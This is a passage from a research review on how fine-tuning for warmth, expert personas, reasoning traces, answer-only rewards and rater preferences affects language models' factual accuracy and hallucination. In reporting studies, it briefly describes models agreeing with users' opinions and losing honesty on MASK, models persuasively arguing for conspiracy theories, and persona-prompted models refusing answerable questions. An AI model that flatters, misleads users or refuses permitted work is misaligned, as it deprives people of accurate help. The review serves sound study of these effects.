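| MASK | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |

On the first four tests, which depend most on factual knowledge, the neutral-tone models lost an average of 6.7 points and the warm models lost 6.6. Warmth therefore made almost no difference on average, but its effect varied by model. The warm versions of Llama and Qwen3 did about one point worse than the neutral versions, while the warm version of DeepSeek-R1 did nearly three points better.

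DeepSeek-R1 may be a special case because it normally writes out its reasoning before answering. Training it on ordinary ChatGPT answers, which don't include such reasoning, could weaken that habit whatever the tone of the answers. Warmth may have slightly reduced the other two models' accuracy on TriviaQA, but with 500 questions, a gap of four points could easily be due to chance. Shi and colleagues also counted a trivia answer as correct only if it matched the reference wording, so a chattier answer could be marked wrong even if it was right.

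Shi and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to distribution shift, a mismatch between the text a model trains on and the tasks it later performs. ShareGPT contains long conversations on many subjects, whereas the tests mostly require one short, exact answer. A model that adapts to the conversations could become worse at the tests even if its tone stays the same.

### What each control rules out

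The two controls differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| | Cold control (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Neutral-tone control (Shi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Training answers | Rewritten to be direct and unemotional | ChatGPT's original answers |
| Conversations | 1,617, used twice | 15,870, used once |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 for the open models | 0.00002 |
| Models | 32 billion parameters and up | 8 billion parameters |
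| Factual tests | Free-text answers | Mostly multiple choice or exact match |

The cold control shows that fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't have to make a large model less accurate. It doesn't show that warmth caused the whole difference between the warm and cold models, because coldness is also a style and may help with factual questions. Suppose that fine-tuning lowers accuracy by four points, the cold style's concision raises it by four, and a warm style lowers it by three. The cold model would then match its starting model and the warm one would lose seven points, although warmth caused only three of them. The cold version of Llama 70B became more accurate than its starting model, so this is a realistic possibility. For GPT-4o, the researchers also used a lower learning rate for cold training than for warm training, which could have limited the cold model's loss of accuracy.

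The neutral-tone control shows that warmth doesn't cause all of a warm model's errors. In small models trained on thousands of conversations, training on ordinary answers reduced accuracy as much, on average, as training on warm ones. But Shi and colleagues' models took about two and a half times as many training steps as Ibrahim and colleagues' open models, at twice the learning rate, so damage from fine-tuning itself could have hidden a smaller effect of tone. The language model that rewrote old ChatGPT answers in a warm tone may also have tidied their format or corrected mistakes, which would have improved the warm training set.

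Ibrahim and colleagues did not train cold versions of their two smallest models, and Shi and colleagues did not test large ones. The results are therefore compatible if fine-tuning on ShareGPT makes small models less accurate whatever the tone, but makes larger models less accurate only when the tone is warm. Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning Ibrahim and colleagues' larger models in a neutral tone as a control and having them answer in free text.

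The studies also disagree about emotional messages. Ibrahim and colleagues found that sadness widened the gap between warm models and their starting models. When Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to factual questions, the starting version of Llama lost 14 points on medical reasoning, sometimes because it referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. A warm version trained on a different dataset lost only 4. On trivia, the starting version lost 4 points and the warm version lost 5. The test had no neutral-tone version, so it can't separate the effect of warmth from that of the new training data.

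### Tone chosen by task

Shi and colleagues tried to reduce distribution shift with that other training set. It contained 4,803 questions, most of them similar to the test tasks. GPT-4o answered each question once in a warm tone and once in a tone chosen for the task: direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm for correcting users' mistakes, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

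Training on the new set's warm answers lowered accuracy on the four factual tests by an average of only 0.7 points, compared with 6.6 points for the warm ShareGPT answers. This supports the distribution-shift explanation, but the new set was also less than a third the size of the ShareGPT set, and some of its questions came from the training portions of the same tests. Practice on those questions can't directly explain the smaller losses on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which contributed no training questions, but the smaller amount of training might. These explanations are hard to separate without a neutral-tone version of the new set.

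Choosing the tone by task did not protect factual accuracy better than using a warm tone. It lowered scores on the same four tests by an average of 1.4 points. On MedQA, the models trained to use a professional tone for medical questions scored 2 to 4 points lower than the warm ones, although they did as well or better on medical reasoning in two of the three cases. These differences are again small enough to be chance, and GPT-4o wrote the answers separately for each tone, so the answers may differ in facts as well as tone.

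Choosing the tone by task did more to improve honesty and reduce agreement with the user. On MASK, the warm versions of all three models scored 9 to 23 points lower than their starting models. With tones chosen by task, Qwen3 improved by 20 points, while the other two lost 6 and 8. Llama also became less likely to choose the answer that matched the user's opinion, but it still did so more than 90% of the time.

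Shi and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded empathy. They trained only one model this way. Its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its trivia accuracy fell from 35% to 29%. This experiment also had no neutral control.

### Training and prompting an expert persona

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of training a model on expert personas. The researchers had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 write 12 persona prompts: eight for experts, such as a mathematician or a software engineer, and four for general roles, such as a critic or a safety monitor. Each model they tested answered questions with and without a persona, then judged which answer was better. They then fine-tuned the model on the persona answers it had preferred, leaving out the persona prompt,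 so that it would give similar answers without one.

The table compares MMLU accuracy with no persona, with a prompt matched to the subject, and after this training.

| Model | No persona | Persona prompt | Persona training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 67.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 59.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 68.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 51.8% |
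| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 52.6% |

Training clearly reduced accuracy in Qwen2.5, slightly reduced it in one of the R1 models, and made almost no difference in the other three. The persona answers could contain different facts from the plain ones, and some of the personas weren't experts, so the results don't isolate the effect of an expert persona. The models wrote all the answers themselves, so training probably introduced few new facts, which may be why it reduced accuracy so little.

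In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three models on 11 personas, including a "mathematical" one devoted to logic and precision, and reported no loss on common benchmarks. A strong change of character therefore need not lower benchmark scores. The result is weaker evidence about free-text answers, because most of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also kept their scores on standard tests while making more errors in free text.

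Prompted personas had larger effects in Hu and colleagues' tests. In their comparison of prompt lengths, MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a label of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens. They suggest that the extra text shifts the model toward following instructions and that this interferes with recall, but they did not test this directly.

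The same prompts often improved style and format. On 80 conversational tasks, which another model scored from 1 to 10, the long expert descriptions raised average scores in five of eight categories. Scores rose by 0.65 points for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering, but fell by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. Each category had only ten tasks. In one case, Mistral correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least three with two dice, but got it wrong when told to be a mathematician.

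The very large losses in the table probably don't reflect missing knowledge. On social science questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four letters. The "expert" prompt for those questions described only a capable and helpful assistant. It seems to have disrupted how the model chose a letter, and the result is weak evidence of what happens when a model adopts an expert's manner.

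Hu and colleagues' remedy, PRISM, adds a switch that turns the persona training on or off for each question. In Qwen2.5, this kept MMLU accuracy at 71.7% and raised the score for conversational tasks from 7.56 to 7.76. Like Shi and colleagues' chosen tones, PRISM applies a style only where it is likely to help, but it uses the starting model to answer most factual questions.

Expert prompts mostly made no difference to accuracy in tests by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, although they reliably improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's. *Stop Telling AI Who to Be* describes the tests, in which six models answered graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt. The wrong kind of expert sometimes reduced accuracy. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a mismatched role could make a model refuse a question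 in more than 10 of 25 attempts because it supposedly lacked the expertise. Telling models to answer like a toddler reduced accuracy in four of the six.

The effect can also depend on the cases. Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Paradox*, told five medical models that they were emergency physicians or nurses, then asked them to choose between self-care, routine care and emergency care. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on emergency cases and fell by about 10 on routine ones. Calibration also improved on emergency cases and worsened on routine ones. The persona may make a model more likely to choose emergency care, which is correct more often in an emergency department. If so, neither the gain nor the loss would show a change in medical knowledge.

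Describing a persona as cautious or bold didn't reliably make models behave that way either. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B directed more patients to emergency care with a "cautious" physician persona than with a "bold" one, but MedGemma 27B directed fewer.

### Why prompting results may not carry over to training

A persona prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so removing it restores the model's earlier behaviour. Fine-tuning does change the weights, so it can also make the model forget facts. A persona that doesn't reduce accuracy when prompted may therefore still reduce it when trained into the model.

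A persona prompt can reduce accuracy even when training on the persona would not. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the persona prompt lowered Llama's MMLU score by 22 points, while persona training did not lower it. Training with no persona text in the prompt avoids any confusion that text causes. Ibrahim and colleagues found a different pattern with warmth, where prompting usually did less harm than training and its effects were less consistent across models. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the same warm prompt reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on school mathematics from 91.5% to 84.6% but raised Llama 3.1 8B's from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because its detailed instructions helped the weaker model organize its work.

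How strongly a model responds to a persona prompt also depends on how it was trained. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) reports that after further training, persona effects were on average between 0.76 and 4.96 times as strong as in the pretrained model. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of persona attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. A result for one prompted model therefore doesn't reliably predict the result even for another prompted model.

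Training can also spread a behaviour beyond the role in which the model learned it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites evidence that a quirk trained into one persona can appear throughout a deployed model, and studies how this depends on the relation between the persona in the training data and the model's usual assistant persona. For example, a model trained to sound certain as a cardiologist might also sound certain about tax law.

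Prompting and fine-tuning can also give a model different access to facts. *InterviewSim* (2026) compared two ways of making Qwen3-8B imitate real people from their interviews. One put 100 examples in the prompt, and the other used them to fine-tune a separate LoRA adapter for each person. The fine-tuned models matched people's personalities better (77.8% against 74.8%) but contradicted what those people had said more often (16.6% against 13.8%), probably because the prompted model had the examples in front of it while the fine-tuned ones relied on what they had learned in training. This is a realistic drawback of building a persona into the weights, but the change of manner didn't cause it.

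### An internal direction linked to hallucination

Persona vectors, a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, offer a possible account of how a change in manner could affect accuracy. The method looks at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. As Lambert explains, researchers start with a description of a trait and collect activations from responses that show it and responses that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

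v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait)

Here h is the list of activations for one response. Abdullahi and colleagues note that researchers have linked such internal representations to traits including a tendency to hallucinate. Researchers monitor a trait by measuring how far a model's activations extend in the direction of v. They can also add a multiple of v while the model writes, and a negative multiple suppresses the trait.

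The same measurement suggests how training data could shift a model towards hallucination even if every training answer is true. Suppose a model, before fine-tuning, often invents details when it writes confident prose full of exact figures. Its activations for such prose would then lie far along the hallucination direction. A physician's answers might produce similar activations because they are also confident and full of figures, although the figures are correct. Training the model on these answers would move its usual activations in that direction, including on questions where it doesn't know the figures.

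How much a change of style affects another trait depends on the angle between their directions. If training moves the activations a distance d along the direction for a style, the movement along the direction for the other trait is

change = d × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. At 90 degrees the other trait doesn't change, and at 60 degrees it changes by half of d. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies this reasoning to warmth and compliance with harmful requests. The two directions were close together in Llama 3.1 8B but not in the Mistral and Qwen models, so the same warm training could have different side effects in each. Fine-tuning itself also changed the angle, which means that a measurement on the starting model can't fully predict the result.

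No published study appears to have measured the angle between an expert style and the hallucination direction. Researchers could also compare physicians' answers with neutral-tone versions that contain the same facts. If only the physicians' wording produced activations far along the hallucination direction, the persona would be a likely cause of later errors. If both versions did, the facts or the amount of detail would be more likely causes. This comparison could mislead, because a vector made from two averages captures anything that differs between the two sets of responses. If the hallucinated responses were longer or more specific than the accurate ones, the vector would partly represent length or detail, and an accurate expert answer could score high just for being long or detailed.

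## Training on reasoning templates

Developers often want a specialist model to reason like a professional as well as sound like one. A physician's differential diagnosis lists the possible causes of a patient's symptoms and rules them out one by one. A legal analysis states the issue, gives the rule, applies it to the case and reaches a conclusion. A model can learn either form through supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, which researchers call reasoning traces. Usually a stronger model (the teacher) writes the traces and a smaller one (the student) learns to reproduce them, a process called distillation.

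The student can learn the form much faster than the facts, as with the kidney limits in the metformin example. Thousands of medical traces may contain the argument that a disease is less likely because the patient lacks some sign, but only one or two may show whether a particular sign rules out a particular disease. Developers usually keep only traces that end in the correct answer, but a trace can reach that answer through a false statement about physiology.

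### Flawed reasoning in mathematics

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, tested how much the correctness of a trace matters. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, then separated the 22,222 solutions with the right final answer from the 25,778 with a wrong one. They fine-tuned separate copies of four models on each set. On five mathematics tests, the models trained only on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones, and 94.7% of their gain over the starting models. With the standard training loss, Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy rose from 19.1% to 42.8% after training on correct solutions and to 43.2% after training on wrong ones.

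A wrong solution can still teach something. One of the problems is to compute the product 8/4 × 12/8 × … × 2008/2004, in which almost everything cancels. The flawed solution started counting at 2 instead of 1 and got 251.5 instead of 502, but a student can learn from it how to recognize the pattern, write out the terms and cancel them.

The student models also seem to have learned the method rather than the answers. Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 21.5 points on the problems for which it had trained on wrong solutions. Training Qwen3-8B-Base on 444 problems it could already solve helped about as much as training it on 3,000 random ones.

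These results are weak evidence about factual recall. A student that has learned to cancel fractions can work out the next product from the numbers in the question, but it can't work out a drug's kidney limit by reasoning if it never learned it. Yu and colleagues also found differences of only about a point on tests of science, general reasoning and code, but those scores depend on the final answer and not on whether the facts in the reasoning are correct. Some of the gains probably came from learning to give a usable answer, since Qwen3-4B-Base began at 16.2% on a four-option science test where guessing would score 25%. Many of the wrong solutions were nearly right, so the finding applies to solutions with small errors and not to nonsensical ones.

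### Medical traces

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) checked the facts in the reasoning itself. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote two reasoning traces for each of 10,178 medical exam questions, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these traces. They then had another model, Kimi-K2.6, judge each step of the fine-tuned model's reasoning on 1,273 test questions, instructing it to ignore tone and fluency.

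Training raised accuracy from 72.9% to 76.3% for single answers and from 74.7% to 84.1% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers. It also reduced calibration error from 0.096 to 0.034. But the share of reasoning steps containing a factual error rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. Two clinical experts, who rated 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, found a smaller increase, from about 23% to 36%. They found errors in only 4% and 8% of the teacher's steps, so the student wasn't simply copying the teacher's mistakes.

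Even on questions that both versions of the student answered correctly, the share of steps with errors rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. On one such question, the distilled version confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it. The gap persisted when the researchers swapped the tone of the two models' steps and when they hid the correct answer from the judge, though its size varied with the judge, from 7.7 to 19.8 points. About a quarter of the gap came from the 4.3% of traces for which the teacher was given the correct option and reasoned towards it.

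Training on unknown facts could explain some of this pattern. A weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, raised the error rate only to 41.1%, perhaps because its traces contained fewer facts that the student lacked. The increase was also smaller in larger students, at about 6 points for Qwen3-14B and 8 for Qwen3-32B. Schulman had predicted this kind of problem for small models that learn from larger ones. The exception was Mistral 7B, which began with much lower accuracy and more errors. Training on the teacher's traces improved its reasoning steps. The experiment can't separate the effect of the expert form from that of the teacher's facts.

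Other medical studies also report mixed results. *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) found that training on reasoning traces raised accuracy by an average of 3.9 points. According to *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025), supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy in medicine and mathematics but caused an average drop of 38.9% in a measure of how much the reasoning steps contributed. In *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026), fine-tuning on clinical traces left hallucination on questions about medical research almost unchanged (0.145, compared with 0.140).

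*MedCaseReasoning* (2025) reports a more favourable result. The researchers extracted clinicians' reasons from published case reports, and each model to be trained joined them into a reasoning trace without adding information. Training improved the models' diagnoses, and their traces covered a larger share of the clinicians' reasons. But adding false statements to a trace doesn't lower that share, so it can't show whether the reasoning became more accurate overall.

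### Distillation, reinforcement learning and recall

Developers of general-purpose reasoning models often begin with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to problems in fields such as mathematics and code. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu et al., 2025) provides a larger comparison, of models trained in both stages with models trained in only one. The table gives accuracy on two closed-book tests, first without reasoning training and then with it.

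| Training | Models compared | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Both stages | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Both stages | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| Both stages | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
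| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Distillation only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1 distilled | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| Distillation only | Qwen2.5-32B → R1 distilled | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| Distillation only | Llama 3.1 8B → R1 distilled | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
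| Distillation only | Llama 3.3 70B → R1 distilled | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| Distillation only | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

All four models with both stages improved on both tests. The distilled models did worse on average, but two of the five improved on TriviaQA. Three problems weaken the evidence for the full pipeline. DeepSeek-V3 and the smaller GLM-4 model are finished chat models, not the versions that reasoning training started from. Both Qwen3-32B figures come from the same weights, so they show the effect of reasoning before answering, not of training. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that the released models differ in their training data and settings.

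They identify two behaviours that contribute to the errors. In "flaw repetition", a model keeps returning to the same mistaken idea in different words. DeepMath-Zero once repeated a false quotation from a television series until it had no room left for an answer. Flaw repetition appeared in 17.8% of its wrong answers on SimpleQA, compared with 9.7% for a distilled 7B model and 5.6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. On TriviaQA, the distilled model had the highest rate, 17.9%. In "think-answer mismatch", the final answer contradicts the reasoning. This occurred in 4.6% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong SimpleQA answers and 1.0% for each of the other two models. Together the two behaviours account for less than a quarter of any model's errors, so most errors must have another cause.

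The size of the weight change doesn't explain the losses either. The weights of GLM-4-Z1-32B moved about seven times as far as those of Qwen3-14B, yet only Qwen3-14B lost accuracy on SimpleQA. A small change can impair recall of old facts if it affects closely related ones, as the experiments with invented towns showed.

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) reached a different conclusion about DeepSeek-R1. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2% of questions truthfully, compared with 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3. On HaluEval, where a model must decide which of two answers is correct, R1's accuracy was 51.8% and V3's was 70.6%. These results may differ from those on recall because the two tests measure resistance to misconceptions and the ability to judge answers. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the effect of the full pipeline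 is still debated.

The same study's scores for distilled models are harder to interpret. The distilled version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 11.6% on HaluEval, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it may often have failed to answer in the required format.

### Rewards for the final answer alone

Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 did not, and traced most of the errors to false reasoning steps. They suspect that the reward is responsible. In a common method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and training compares their rewards:

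A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

When an answer's advantage, A, is positive, training makes every token in the answer more likely, including the tokens in its reasoning. If two answers out of eight are correct and earn 1 point each, while the others earn none, each correct answer has an A of 1.73. If the reasoning in a correct answer contains a false statement, training reinforces that statement as strongly as the correct conclusion.

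Li and Ng add three theoretical reasons why such rewards could cause hallucination. First, when correct answers are rare, the training signal is mostly zero with occasional large jumps. If the chance of a correct answer is p, their variance formula implies that the signal's spread relative to its average is √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01. Second, the model has to keep trying varied answers to find one that earns a reward, and some of these will be invented. Third, a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so nothing pushes it to change. These arguments explain unstable or stalled training better than they explain why a model would lose facts it already knew.

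Their remedy, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), checks each sentence of the reasoning against a source. The sentence gets a score f of 1 if the source supports it, −1 if the source contradicts it and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average of these scores to the reward for the answer, then adjusts A for each sentence:

A for the sentence = |A| × f if f is 1 or −1, and A if f is 0

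False sentences therefore become less likely and true ones more likely, whether or not the final answer is correct.

Training Qwen2.5-7B-Base with FSPO on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia evidence and about 8,000 mathematics problems raised its score from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval and from 65.2% to 89.5% on school mathematics. FSPO also did better than ordinary GRPO on HaluEval and a harder mathematics test when both used the same data, so the extra practice doesn't explain the whole gain. The method needs a reliable source for every factual question, which could be expensive to provide in medicine or law.

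In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) directly tested whether a model remembers false statements from rewarded answers. They trained six open models with GRPO, collected false statements from the reasoning behind correct answers, and wrote a multiple-choice question for each, with the false statement as an option. After training, the models were 4.83 percentage points more likely to choose these statements, compared with 0.17 points for false statements that had received no reward. When "None of the above" was the correct answer, the models chose it 7.23 points less often than before training.

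Correcting the mistake within the reasoning hardly helped. If a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona and then retracts it, a reward for the final answer still reinforces the first claim. Models retained retracted statements about as well as the others, with a difference of at most 0.18 points in any model. The effect was strongest on difficult questions, where correct answers are rare and each has a larger A.

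Answer-only rewards can still improve recall overall. In the same experiments, accuracy on new questions rose by 3.2 points for trivia and 8.9 points for questions about articles and stories. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for correct trivia answers and raised its TriviaQA score from 60.1% to 70.0%. The model also improved from 30.7% to 34.9% on questions from Google searches, which were not in the training data. The losses that Yao and colleagues found after reinforcement learning alone may therefore come more from the mathematics problems, or from starting with a model that had not learned to reason, than from the reward itself.

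### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning can also help a model recall facts without further training. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models with reasoning switched on and off, so the stored knowledge was the same in both conditions. Reasoning improved recall in all three, even though most questions asked for a single fact and required no deduction.

Part of the benefit of reasoning came simply from producing more text. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 20.6% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified with reasoning off and 27.9% with it on. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, it answered 26.2% correctly. The extra tokens apparently gave the model more computation to retrieve the answer.

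Related facts also helped, especially when the model had many attempts at a question. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini gave a wrong name without reasoning but the right one after listing the earlier kings. The researchers extracted such facts from the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of reasoning's benefit, as measured over many attempts.

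The same process can also lead the model to wrong answers. Gemini answered 41.4% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly when all the checkable facts in its reasoning were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question. A medical model that has learned to fill its reasoning with doubtful facts could therefore lose some of the benefit of reasoning.

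More reflection doesn't reliably correct such errors. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that, on questions about internet standards, reasoning that ended in a hallucination contained about twice as many explicit reflections as reasoning that ended correctly. Editing the reasoning to correct it reversed the hallucination in only 22.5% of cases. Reasoning also can't supply many of the facts a model never stored. Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered no more than a fifth of them.

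Training a model on reasoning traces need not be harmful if the model generated them itself. Ma and Hewitt also fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on its own reasoning, keeping only traces that led to correct answers. Its TriviaQA score rose from 60.1% to 63.8%, a smaller gain than reinforcement learning produced. A model's own traces can contain false statements, but training on them doesn't make it imitate a teacher model with more knowledge.

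## Why raters and reward models favour answers that sound expert

Ma and Hewitt could reward correct answers because every trivia question has a reference answer. An explanation of a diagnosis or advice about a contract usually has none, so developers rely on preference tuning, which uses people's judgments instead. If raters treat an expert manner as a sign of accuracy, they will favour answers that sound expert, and a model trained on their ratings will learn that manner whether or not the facts are right.

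### Readers who miss errors in fluent text

Early evidence of this problem came from inexpensive imitations of ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT answers that users had posted online. For 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

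The same training did not improve on the starting models in tests with fixed answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about topics covered in Wikipedia, accuracy began to fall as training data grew. In one example, the prompt asked how one reinforcement-learning algorithm improves on another. The copy's answer had an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, just like ChatGPT's, but the content was completely wrong. A crowd worker who didn't know the subject would have had to look it up to notice the errors.

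The raters' approval was partly deserved, because the starting models often failed to follow instructions at all and the copies stayed on task. The raters noticed that improvement but missed that the copies' knowledge had not improved. The 70% figure also includes ties. Imitation could teach facts, though, when the training data concentrated on them. Training on about 6,000 ChatGPT examples resembling Natural Questions brought a copy's accuracy on that test close to ChatGPT's.

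Even doctors can be willing to act on false medical claims. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that tested 20 doctors in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals. Each read four research abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and half made deliberately false ones with plausible explanations. The doctors said they would act on the abstract in 31 of 40 ratings of accurate abstracts and 23 of 40 ratings of false ones. Of the abstracts they would have acted on, 57% were accurate, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

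The doctors accepted false abstracts 58% of the time and true ones 78% of the time, so Yesil overstates the result in concluding that they accepted both almost equally often. With so few ratings, the true difference could be anywhere from none to large (odds ratio 2.55, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 6.73). The doctors also gave both kinds similar scores for accuracy (3.15 for the true abstracts and 2.88 for the false) and for structure (3.23 and 3.20).

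The abstracts that doctors would act on had higher scores for perceived accuracy, precision and structure, but not for grammar. Yesil takes this to mean that persuasive writing drove the decisions. It could equally mean that doctors who already believed a claim rated the abstract more generously. All the abstracts came from the same model and were about equally well written, so the study shows that good prose did not help doctors spot false claims. The study would have needed badly written versions of the same abstracts to show that good prose made doctors believe the false claims.

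A randomized trial with 44 physicians had a similar limitation. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that the physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. For one group, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the model's suggestions. About 70% of participants consulted the model, and those who received flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so training in AI evidently didn't make them immune. But the other group received correct advice, which may have raised their scores and accounted for part of the gap.

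People can also find a model more informative when it is arguing for something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Participants rated the model that argued for the theory as more informative and more collaborative, and came away with more trust in AI. The models differed in position as well as style, and people probably find it more pleasant to hear that a suspicion may be justified than to have it disputed. Even so, training on these ratings would have rewarded the less truthful model.

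Styles other than an expert manner can also raise trust. In a Penn State study described in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. Polish may help too. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), readers rated research abstracts edited by a language model above those written by people alone or by models alone. Editing can make the content clearer as well as the prose smoother, so some of that preference may be justified.

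### What crowd workers reward

Unlike the studies of physicians, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied style deliberately. It first examined what a single quality score measures. One group of crowd workers rated 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, and another group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The workers also agreed least about factual errors.

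Workers' judgments of fact depended partly on their overall impression of a text. Some of the texts were attention checks that answered a different prompt from the one shown. Workers marked these texts as containing more factual errors, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

For the second experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions that made models write assertively or cautiously, and in technical or simple language. Crowd workers checked 1,500 of the resulting texts, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The crowd workers missed many factual errors, more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. The crowd workers reported more errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious texts. These texts tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

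Unlike a confident tone, technical language did not mislead raters in this experiment. It made no significant difference to how many factual errors the crowd workers reported, and the researchers found fewer errors in texts with long words and technical terms. Tone and vocabulary are hard to separate completely, though, because workers tended to rate complex texts as more assertive.

Overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Better answers may also sound more certain, so these correlations don't show that assertiveness raised the scores. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence of bias, although the researchers knew what they were testing and may have been able to guess which instruction had produced each text.

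That comparison also comes closest here to showing that careful readers are fooled less. The difference may be due to time as much as expertise, because the researchers could look up each claim. The physicians in the German study had the expertise, but a false result in an abstract can be impossible to detect without the original data.

### Models as judges

Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Gudibande and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare their copies' answers with ChatGPT's, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers'. It often rated the copies' answers as equal or better, even though the copies had gained no factual accuracy.

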